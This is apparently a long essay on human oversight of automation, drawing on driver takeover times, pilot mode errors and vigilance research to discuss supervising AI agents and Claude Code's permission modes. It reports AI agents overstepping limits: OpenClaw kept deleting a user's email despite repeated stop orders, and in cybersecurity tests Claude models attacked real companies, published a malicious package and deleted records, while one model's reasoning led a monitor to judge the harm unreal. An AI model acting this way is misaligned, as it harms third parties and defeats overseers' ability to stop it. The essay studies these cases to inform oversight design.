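Older drivers need only 18% longer on average to take back control, but about five times as many of them miss the 7-second deadline. If a designer gave each group only its mean time, more than 40% of the drivers in either group would take over too late.

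These percentages are rough. The older drivers faced little urgency and would probably have hurried if they had seen a crash coming. The last column also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. With an ordinary bell curve, only 0.1% of the older drivers would miss the 10-second deadline, instead of 1.2%.

### Touching the brake is not the same as understanding

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first intervention, which may be a bad one. Some experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. People also react fastest when a crash is imminent, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger.

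Liang and colleagues distinguish between being physically ready to drive and consciously controlling the car. They cite research showing that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time before they deliberately steer or brake varies much more, because they first have to work out what is going on.

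Even after taking back control, a driver needs time to settle. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analyzed two simulator experiments and found that steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to stabilize after a takeover. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates stress, took longer. In both experiments, it was still changing between the last two periods they compared, which began ten and twelve seconds in.

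In the studies reviewed, the alert came an average of only 6 seconds before the limit. If a driver intervenes after 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time, and needs another eight to ten to drive steadily, regaining control takes 11 to 13 seconds. This total is rough because it adds times from separate studies, but it is at least four times the average takeover time. With an average warning, the driver would have to deal with the hazard while still regaining control.

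### How much time should the car give?

Liang and colleagues list experiments that gave drivers 2 to 60 seconds to take back control, with recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Many researchers use 7 seconds, a figure from a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, who pointed out that drivers given 7 seconds had a poor grasp of the situation around them.

The recommendations differ partly because researchers have different goals. One study recommended 45 seconds over 15 because older drivers felt better with more time, while another, which aimed for a handover that was both safe and efficient, found 10 seconds acceptable. The suitable time also depends on speed. In one experiment, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

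Giving everyone a very long warning may not help, because drivers who get a request long before they can see a reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. In the version of their review published in 2026, Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the warning time rises above what a driver needs but get worse again once it becomes unnecessarily long. They recommend that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, so that a driver reading a book would get an earlier warning than one watching the road. The idea is promising but not yet a tested design, because the inverted U is still only qualitative and designers cannot use it to calculate how many seconds a given driver should get.

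Regulators have still had to set specific time limits. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 22, 2021 (United Nations, 2020), covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without requiring the driver to watch the road. The text from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) requires the car to alert the driver to take over when it cannot handle a situation, and to keep driving in the meantime. Within 4 seconds of the first alert, the car must escalate the warning and add one that the driver can feel, such as a vibration.

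If the driver still does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk maneuver". It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting, unless the car or the automation has a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 meters per second squared. It stops in its lane, or in a safer place if it can change lanes to get there. It must then stay stopped until somebody drives it manually, and the driver cannot reactivate the automation without restarting the engine.

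For events that the car can plan for, such as the end of the permitted road, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if nobody responds. At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 meters in 10 seconds and then needs at least another 160 meters to stop at that rate. The request would therefore have to come more than half a kilometer before the event, unless the car slowed down while waiting. For a sudden event, the car can't issue the request until it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

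The regulation also tries to ensure that the driver is able to respond. The car monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it has not detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and at most 15 seconds later it issues a takeover request. When a request begins, any film or game on the car's own screen stops automatically. Taking hold of the wheel does not switch off the automation unless the car also confirms that the driver is paying attention, for example by checking that they are looking at the road.

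The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took 25.7 seconds and would have missed the 10-second deadline. But the regulation also provides for drivers who miss it. If the driver is asleep or ill, the car stops with its hazard lights flashing, which is dangerous on a motorway but much better than driving on with nobody in control.

### A prompt waits, but a running agent does not

A permission prompt gives people more time than any moving car can, because the agent waits for an answer and there is no deadline. Reviewers can use the extra time as drivers do, to check the situation before acting, although nothing forces them to. If the software automatically approved the action after a minute without an answer, reviewers would have a deadline.

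The time a person has to interrupt an agent runs from the moment the problem becomes visible until the harm occurs, and its length depends mainly on what the agent is doing. In the login example, the agent deletes the check for expired tokens in a working copy of the code. This hurts nobody until the change reaches customers, so a developer who notices it an hour later may still be in time. If the agent sends an email to the wrong person, there is almost no time to interrupt. If it deletes a thousand emails in batches, a faster interrupt saves more of them.

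In some respects, stopping an agent is easier than taking over a car. Pressing Escape takes less skill than steering, and once a coding agent has stopped, the developer can usually take as long as they want to work out what happened. If they needed eight to ten seconds to settle, as a driver does, the delay wouldn't matter.

Noticing and understanding a problem are harder. The hazards in driving experiments are things like stopped cars, which anyone who looks up can recognize, and most of the experiments also sound an alert. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions usually gives no alert, because it is carrying out the task as it understands it. The person has to find the mistake in a trace, a running text record of commands and results, which may look much the same whether or not the agent is doing the right thing. Sustaining that attention is difficult even for someone who reads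 quickly enough to keep up.

A person may be unable to read an agent's actions as fast as the agent performs them. Suppose an agent takes one action every 3 seconds and a person needs 5 seconds to read and understand each one. (These numbers are invented, and real agents vary widely.) The reader falls another 2 seconds behind with every action. The agent performs its thirtieth action after 90 seconds, but the reader does not finish reading it until about 150 seconds. If that action is the first harmful one, the agent has performed 20 more by the time the reader understands it, and it performs another while they reach for the key to stop it. If actions come every *g* seconds and each takes *r* seconds to read, where *r* is longer than *g*, the reader finishes action number *n* about *n*(*r* − *g*) seconds after the agent performs it. A person supervising three such agents has 15 seconds of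 reading to do for every 3 seconds the agents run.

People can skim, which reduces *r* but makes it easier to miss a subtle mistake. They can also wait until something is obviously wrong and then interrupt, which works if the first harmful actions do little damage or can be reversed. A faster agent makes both strategies worse, even if it makes no more mistakes than a slow one, because it does more before anyone can respond.

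### "STOP OPENCLAW"

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had to stop an agent that was deleting her email. She was using her phone to instruct OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts. She had asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

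Her real inbox was much larger. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, an agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its context window, the working memory of a session. When the window fills up, the software shortens the earlier part of the session, a step called compaction. Yue wrote afterwards that during compaction the agent had lost her original instruction to wait. It still had the task of cleaning up the inbox.

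Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes the screenshot she shared. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. A comment in its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed the processes.

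The main problem was that her orders had no effect, rather than how quickly she reacted. She had noticed something odd by 6:00 and decided to stop the agent by 6:01, so less than two minutes passed between her first question and her first order. Although she had made the right decision, the agent kept working for more than another minute between that order and her last one, and then she had to get to the computer. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she had enough knowledge by then but lacked causal power.

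According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw is hard-coded to stop when it receives the plain message "stop." If they were right, she could have stopped the agent from her phone, but none of her three orders consisted of that word alone. Under Regulation 157, a driver doesn't have to remember a command. The means of switching off the automation must be visible whenever it is active, and the driver can override its control of the speed by braking harder than it does.

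Yue also thought she had a blocking gate. Her instruction to wait for approval would have given her unlimited time if the software had enforced it. But it existed only as text in the agent's context, so compaction could remove it, and she then unexpectedly had to race to stop the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) concludes from the same incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and adds that intervention "may arrive too late" once an agent is running.

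Later retellings described more damage than the evidence shows. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who told a conference in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The command in the screenshot excluded recent emails and those on the list, and the screenshot does not show how many emails were gone when Yue reached the computer. This single case, which Yue called a rookie mistake, also cannot show how often people fail to stop an agent in time.

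### Timing people against agents

Two studies of agents come close to measuring takeover time, but neither measures how long a person takes to stop an agent after a harmful action. Anthropic counted how often users interrupt Claude Code, and Yan's experiment with 113 people measured the total time they spent answering prompts and setting permission rules. The driving results can therefore suggest what slows people down, but not how many seconds they need to stop an agent.

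Researchers could measure this directly by planting a harmful action at an unpredictable point in a long session and timing how long it takes from when the action appears in the trace until the agent halts, not until the person first types an objection. They would also need to count the actions the agent completes in that time and report the participants who never stop it, whom the driving experiments left out of their averages.

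## How do people lose track of which mode the automation is in?

People who supervise an automated system need to know what it is doing now and what it will do next. This is difficult when the system has several modes and behaves differently in each.

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a rainy night when Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 mph in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and no indicator in the car showed that it was engaged. He took his foot off the pedal to slow down on the ramp. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control accelerated the car, and he lost control as it sped into an empty intersection.

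Looking at the controls would not have helped him, because they look the same whether the cruise control is merely switched on or has a stored speed that the driver is overriding with the pedal. If the driver lifts their foot, the car keeps slowing down in the first case and holds 40 mph in the second. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understands the system perfectly can't tell which will happen unless they remember what they did earlier. The switch to holding the stored speed was also the only change the cruise control could make without the driver pressing something.

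### Mode error and mode awareness

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a system but is taken while the system is in another. For example, pressing "mute" on a universal remote won't silence the television if the remote is still set to control the video recorder. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) defines mode awareness as a supervisor's ability "to track and to anticipate the behavior of automated systems". By this definition, a pilot lacks mode awareness if they can name the current mode but don't know that the aircraft is about to leave it.

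Researchers first studied mode errors in simple programs such as word processors, which act only in response to the user. A user of these programs has to do something to make a mode error, and the result usually appears quickly. An airliner's automation can carry out a long sequence of steps after one instruction, so a pilot who is mistaken about the mode can also cause harm by doing nothing.

People who select a mode themselves have thought about it at least once, even if they forget it later. But when the aircraft changes mode because it has reached a target altitude or is about to leave its safe speed range, the pilot may not have thought about the new mode. Sarter and Woods note that pilots check the mode indicators when they expect a change, rather than watching them continuously. Pilots are therefore most likely to miss the changes they don't expect.

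A mode can also change as a side effect of a command with another purpose. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. If the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, selecting a lower altitude put it into "open descent" mode, which idles the engines. The pilot apparently didn't realize this. The aircraft descended steeply to keep its speed without power, and the crew discovered the mode change only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

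*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) calls events like this automation surprises. They are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command and gives weak feedback about what it is doing, and the user doesn't fully understand how it works. Crews generally notice a surprise from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then they have lost some of the time they need to correct the problem.

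### Twenty pilots in a simulator

To find out how well pilots track modes, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control. The scenario included situations in which a pilot who had lost track of the automation would answer or act incorrectly. The experimenters also asked questions during quiet parts of the flight.

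Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had deficiencies in each of seven other tasks, four of which appear below.

| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
| --- | --- |
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the mode indications during takeoff | 5 expected both of the important ones |
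| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leave the automatic approach mode close to landing | 7 knew no method, and 7 others mixed methods that work with ones that don't |

The autothrottle controls engine thrust. During takeoff in this aircraft, it pushes the thrust levers forward until 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. When the experimenters asked specifically about the autothrottle, three of the 16 pilots realized what they had missed. Of the four who had mentioned it immediately, one thought disconnecting it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

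The pilots described the abort rather than performing it, so this result reflects what they knew. Some participants argued that a pilot in a real abort might feel the levers moving and hold them back, but Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who doesn't expect the movement would respond in time. They also found that some pilots could explain afterwards how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but had not used that information when planning the abort. They call this inert knowledge.

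Pilots were also slow to notice when indications disappeared. During the final descent, the experimenters switched off the glideslope signal, which guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its indications vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing an indication may be a poor way to show that something is wrong.

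Pilots also made the mistake of entering a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode that would follow it. Five of the six newer pilots did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced ones. Some were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were treating the automation like a human colleague, who would understand that a new target is meant to be followed.

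Experience helped with this mistake, but the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks. The experienced pilots had apparently been unaware of the remaining gaps in their knowledge. One debriefing comment began, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get through ordinary flights with a few familiar methods, so they rarely face situations that expose what they don't know. The evidence that they were overconfident is indirect, because it comes from comparing their performance with pilots' answers to earlier surveys. If they were overconfident, asking users whether they understand an automated system is a poor way to find out.

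The trouble was concentrated around mode changes, and experienced pilots seemed to know this. When air traffic control ordered an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of the 14 reprogrammed the most automated mode instead of switching to a simpler one. They said they had time to reprogram it, and that switching back and forth would make it harder to keep track of the active modes and targets.

### Asiana flight 214

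On July 6, 2013, in good visibility, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 291 passengers died. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777. An experienced captain, on his first flight as an instructor, was supervising him, and a third pilot was observing.

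Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was much too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to an altitude the crew has set. AIN's *Asiana 214* explains that this altitude was 3,000 feet, higher than the aircraft was flying, so the aircraft began to climb.

The trainee corrected this by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. In doing so, he unintentionally switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. He then pointed the nose down, and the aircraft descended with its engines at idle.

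None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD. The trainee had not announced that he was selecting flight level change, although the airline's procedures required it, and the instructor was probably busy with the wing flaps. The crew was also supposed to routinely switch off both flight directors, which display steering guidance. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would incidentally have returned to speed mode and kept the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots. The instructor loosely followed an informal practice of switching both off and then turning his own back on, but the two flight directors were never off together.

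At 500 feet, the speed was exactly 137 knots, so a quick look at it would have been reassuring. But it was falling fast, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 it needed. At that rate, it was about 25 seconds from the ground. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable by then, but they continued. They became aware of the low speed and altitude at about 200 feet, roughly 10 seconds from the ground at the same rate, and did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late for the aircraft to do so.

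The trainee told investigators that he had believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013), a news report on the investigation. His belief had some basis in his simulator training, where, according to Informa Markets, he had seen that the autothrottle "wakes up" and adds thrust if the aircraft gets too slow. It does this when the pilot has disconnected it completely, but not when it is connected and in HOLD. Informa Markets adds that neither Boeing's manuals nor Asiana's training covered this exception. But two pilots from the trainee's class told investigators that an instructor had specifically warned them about it, so he may have heard the warning but not remembered it when he needed it. Unlike the pilots who didn't suspect gaps in their knowledge, he said that he had not felt confident about the system and should have studied it more.

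The airline faulted the design, including the lack of a suitable warning that the speed was dropping. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reports that it also conceded its pilots had failed to monitor the speed and altitude. The NTSB named the crew's mistakes as the probable cause and listed the automation's complexity and inadequate documentation as contributing factors, along with fatigue and poor supervision.

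Mode confusion only partly explains the crash. The airspeed was displayed throughout, so the crew could have seen that the aircraft was slowing without knowing about HOLD. But a pilot who believes the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to check it, and the NTSB attributed the poor monitoring partly to expectations and reliance on automation.

### Permission modes in a coding agent

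Claude Code has six permission modes. The table summarizes Anthropic's documentation of them as of September 2026. The last column lists limits on selecting each mode and ways the mode can change without the user pressing Shift+Tab.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What Claude Code asks about or blocks | What else affects the mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files | Asks before most edits, commands and network access | One of the "yes" options for a command also switches to auto mode |
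| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands, including deletions, in the working folder | Asks before most other commands | The same "yes" option |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that a model reviewer approves | Blocks edits | Approving the plan ends it |
| Auto | Routine reads and edits, and whatever else the model reviewer allows | Blocks actions such as releasing to production or mass deletion in cloud storage | Repeated blocks pause it, and administrators can disable it |
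| Don't ask | Reading, and actions the user has approved in advance | Refuses everything else | The user has to select it when starting |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Asks about a few actions, such as deleting the home folder | Available only if the user enabled it when starting |

The documentation shows where users could lose track of the mode, but not how often they do, so the comparison with pilots is an inference. Unlike Degani's car, Claude Code names the active mode in its status bar, but knowing the name is not always enough to predict what the agent can do.

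Suppose a developer working in auto mode has a saved allow-rule for `python`, which auto mode suspends because it is so broad. Before a delicate task, the developer switches to Manual mode, expecting to approve everything personally. But Anthropic notes that the suspended rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Python commands now run with no prompt and no reviewer, so they get less oversight in Manual mode than they did in auto mode.

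Auto mode can also switch back to manual approval without a command from the user, after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Any allowed action resets the first count but not the second, so a user would have to keep a tally to know when the switch was coming. The switch is hard to miss, because the agent stops and waits for an answer. It is also much safer than the change on flight 214, where the aircraft kept descending while nobody knew that the speed control was off.

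Users are more likely to miss the switch back. Approving the prompted action also resumes auto mode, which returns later decisions to the reviewer. The prompts then stop, and the user has to notice their absence, as with the vanished glideslope. Someone who thinks they are still approving every command may assume the prompts stopped because nothing needs their approval.

Approving a plan also changes the mode, and the first "yes" in the menu doesn't always select the same one. It normally starts auto mode, but it switches to accepting edits automatically if auto mode is unavailable, and it turns off nearly all further prompts if the developer started the session with bypass enabled. Sarter and Woods describe a similar problem in a cockpit where pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle on the same display. The two values looked almost the same, and the mode determined which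 one the entry meant. Claude Code's menu is clearer because it spells out what each option does and puts "BYPASS PERMISSIONS" in capitals, but this only helps users who read the label before pressing the key.

The mode names can also mislead people, because Manual mode is called `default` in the settings, a name left over from when it was the default. A developer on a Pro plan who starts Claude Code with `--permission-mode default` gets Manual mode, but without that option the developer normally gets auto mode. The first session after an installation may also start in Manual mode and the next in auto mode, even if the developer changes nothing. Claude Code does show a notice the first time it starts in auto mode by default.

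The displayed mode can also be wrong. A developer can use a phone to follow a session running on their own computer, and a menu on the phone shows the session's mode. The session never reports bypass mode to the phone, so if someone switches to bypass at the computer, the menu keeps showing the old mode. Earlier versions could show the wrong mode more generally. Anthropic says the earlier error affected only the label, and that permission prompts still followed the actual mode. But a user who saw "Manual" and received no prompts could have concluded that the agent was only reading files.

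### "Confirm before acting" is not a mode

Users can also mistake an instruction for a setting. Anthropic states that asking Claude in the chat to change its permission mode doesn't work. If a developer in bypass mode types "confirm before acting" and the model requests a command without confirming, Claude Code still runs it. The pilots who entered a new altitude without activating a mode to reach it made a similar mistake. But an agent often does follow the instruction, which can make the instruction look more reliable than it is.

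An enforced mode is part of the program that executes the model's tool calls. If the mode requires approval, a command does not run until someone approves it, whatever the model outputs. An instruction is text that the model reads, so it works only if the model takes it into account each time. Compaction can remove the instruction from the context, as happened when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email.

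In auto mode, if the user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the model reviewer blocks matching actions, even ones it would normally allow. The agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that the condition has been met. This is stronger than relying on the agent alone, but the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can still remove it. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching actions in every mode, including bypass. A user who wants to be asked about an action rather than forbid it can write an ask rule, which produces a prompt even in auto and bypass modes.

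Rules have a different weakness, which is that they can be too narrow. A rule for `git push` applies only to that command, while the instruction "don't publish anything yet" covers every way of publishing, including ones the user hasn't thought of. A careful user might need both a rule and an instruction.

Plan mode in Claude Code can be enforced or only an instruction, depending on how the session started. Normally, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. If the user started the session with bypass available, Claude is still told to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt. The mode has the same name in both cases, so the user has to remember how they started the session, which is the same problem that Degani's controls posed.

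### The test environment that was online

People can also be wrong about where an agent is working and what it can reach. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional computer network. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration.

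In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records.

Nobody at Anthropic or at the partner that built the tests knew about the open internet connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. The organizers had relied on a sentence in the prompt that described the environment but could not block the connection.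 Anthropic listed measures that could have revealed the problem or made the incidents less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs during them, and reviewing the records more thoroughly.

It is less clear whether the models' behavior was also a mode error. In July, Anthropic gave a similar explanation, writing that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written about their beliefs. Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model's actions did not change much, and it stopped only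 when the evidence was unambiguous.

A pilot who makes a mode error would normally act differently after learning the true mode, but Mythos 5 mostly did not, so a more accurate description of its environment might not have prevented the attack. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which models interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. The people running the tests, by contrast, simply had a false belief about the connection, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests the day they found signs it was wrong.

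An agent's mistaken account of its surroundings can also mislead whoever is overseeing it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, models that read another model's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and the harm was not real. A human reviewer who read only that reasoning could have made the same mistake. A log of the network connections would have been better evidence, since it does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

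## Why do people stop noticing failures in automation that usually works?

A person can know which mode an automated system is in and still miss its failures. Experiments point to several reasons. People with other work to do look away from a machine that behaves steadily. People searching for something rare stop looking too soon, or their minds wander. People also pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, and they understand a task less well when they haven't been doing it themselves. In an office these causes usually occur together, but experimenters have studied them separately, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

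### Steady automation and a second job

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that relying on automation makes people worse at catching its failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

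For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one. The experiment compared constant with varying performance, so people may relax even with a mediocre system if its performance stays the same.

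When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only when people had to divide their attention. Someone with three tasks can sensibly neglect the one a machine is already doing, as long as the machine works. However, the sessions were short, so these results don't show that a person with no other tasks can monitor a machine well for a whole working day.

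Few developers only watch an agent, since they usually start one so they can work on something else. Monitoring got worse when people had other tasks to do at the same time.

### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Airport screeners and radiologists search for targets that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment on this kind of search, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

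Professionals also show the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and among people looking for hazards on the road. The paper describes the effect as hard to reduce.

The effect can be much larger for targets that are rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. The players had to find 78 kinds of illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these very rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Nobody's safety depended on the game. Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the difference,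 because players had fewer chances to learn what the very rare items looked like. Users of an AI agent have the same difficulty, because they may never have seen the kind of mistake they are supposed to catch.

People miss rare targets partly because they become less willing to say that they have found one. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that low prevalence typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, and that people search for less time before concluding that nothing is there. Some misses come from responding too quickly, and searchers could catch such mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer.

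Becoming less willing to raise an alarm can even be rational. Suppose a reviewer gets an impression of how suspicious each agent action looks. Harmless actions score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The reviewer refuses every action above a threshold *t*. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

*t* = 1 + ½ ln[((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (*C*ᵣ/*C*ₘ)],

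where *b* is the base rate, *C*ᵣ is the cost of refusing a harmless action and *C*ₘ is the cost of letting a harmful one through. The catch rate is then Φ(2 − *t*), with Φ again the standard normal distribution function.

If half the actions are harmful and the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 1 and the reviewer catches 84% of the harmful actions. If only 1% are harmful, the best threshold rises to 3.3 and the catch rate falls to 10%, although the reviewer is just as attentive and as good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. If letting a harmful action through is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best threshold falls back to about 1 and the catch rate returns to 84%, but the reviewer also refuses 16% of the harmless actions. A developer who wants to finish on time has little patience for that many interruptions, and so acts as if missing a harmful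 action mattered little.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer looks properly at every item. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do. Sixty people searched online for a colored T among L shapes in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else.

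People missed more targets when their minds wandered. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. For displays that contained a target, a statistical model that included mind wandering but not target rarity explained accuracy about as well as any other. Models without mind wandering fitted more than a thousand times worse.

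The result is surprising because earlier researchers had mostly attributed the effect to changes in how people decide. But it comes from only one experiment, in which targets were much more common than in mammograms. Dewis and colleagues also relied on participants' own reports and could not assign people to daydream, so other differences between attentive and inattentive moments may have contributed. If the finding holds up, telling reviewers to be more suspicious would do little, because their problem would be that they are thinking about something else.

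Rarity can also have the opposite effect, with people widening a category as clear examples of it become rarer. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who no longer sees dangerous commands might start refusing ones that are only unusual. Cox studied how feedback affects which of the two effects appears. People who approve an agent's actions seldom get feedback on what they missed until something breaks.

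### The same warning again

The brain responds less strongly to a picture it has already processed, including a picture of a security warning. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software. Each image appeared six times, for three seconds at a time, while a scanner measured brain activity.

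Responses in visual areas kept falling over the six viewings. Some other areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but their response to warnings declined similarly. Activity rose in two regions associated with inattention, which Kirwan and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of mind wandering. Participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, so the study shows a loss of attention but doesn't show whether they would have made worse decisions.

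Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied both in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They first put 15 people in a scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days and tracked their eyes as they rated the severity of various warnings. The participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention recovered only partly overnight.

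The second experiment measured what people did. The researchers built an Android app store and recruited students to review its apps, 102 of whom took part long enough to be counted. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to install and rank three apps. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were instructed never to install an app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these four permissions and had been told that the researchers did not run the store and could not vouch for it.

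At the start, the students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused only 55%, while those who saw warnings whose color, layout or animation kept changing still refused 76%.

The decline was too gradual to notice from one day to the next. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional warning in the unchanging design lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. The students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, or about 71 over the three weeks. If the odds of a refusal start at 8 to 1, they fall to about 1.2 to 1 after 71 such reductions, which is a refusal rate of 54%.

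Rarity can't explain this result, because the forbidden permissions appeared in 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings, or 37%. The students did have another reason to give in, since refusing an app meant finding a different one, and over the days they may have noticed that the apps they had wrongly installed did no harm. But that reason applied equally to both groups, which differed only in how the warning looked, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence that people had stopped looking at the familiar design. The smaller drop in the other group, from 87% to 76%, could have come from either inattention or giving in.

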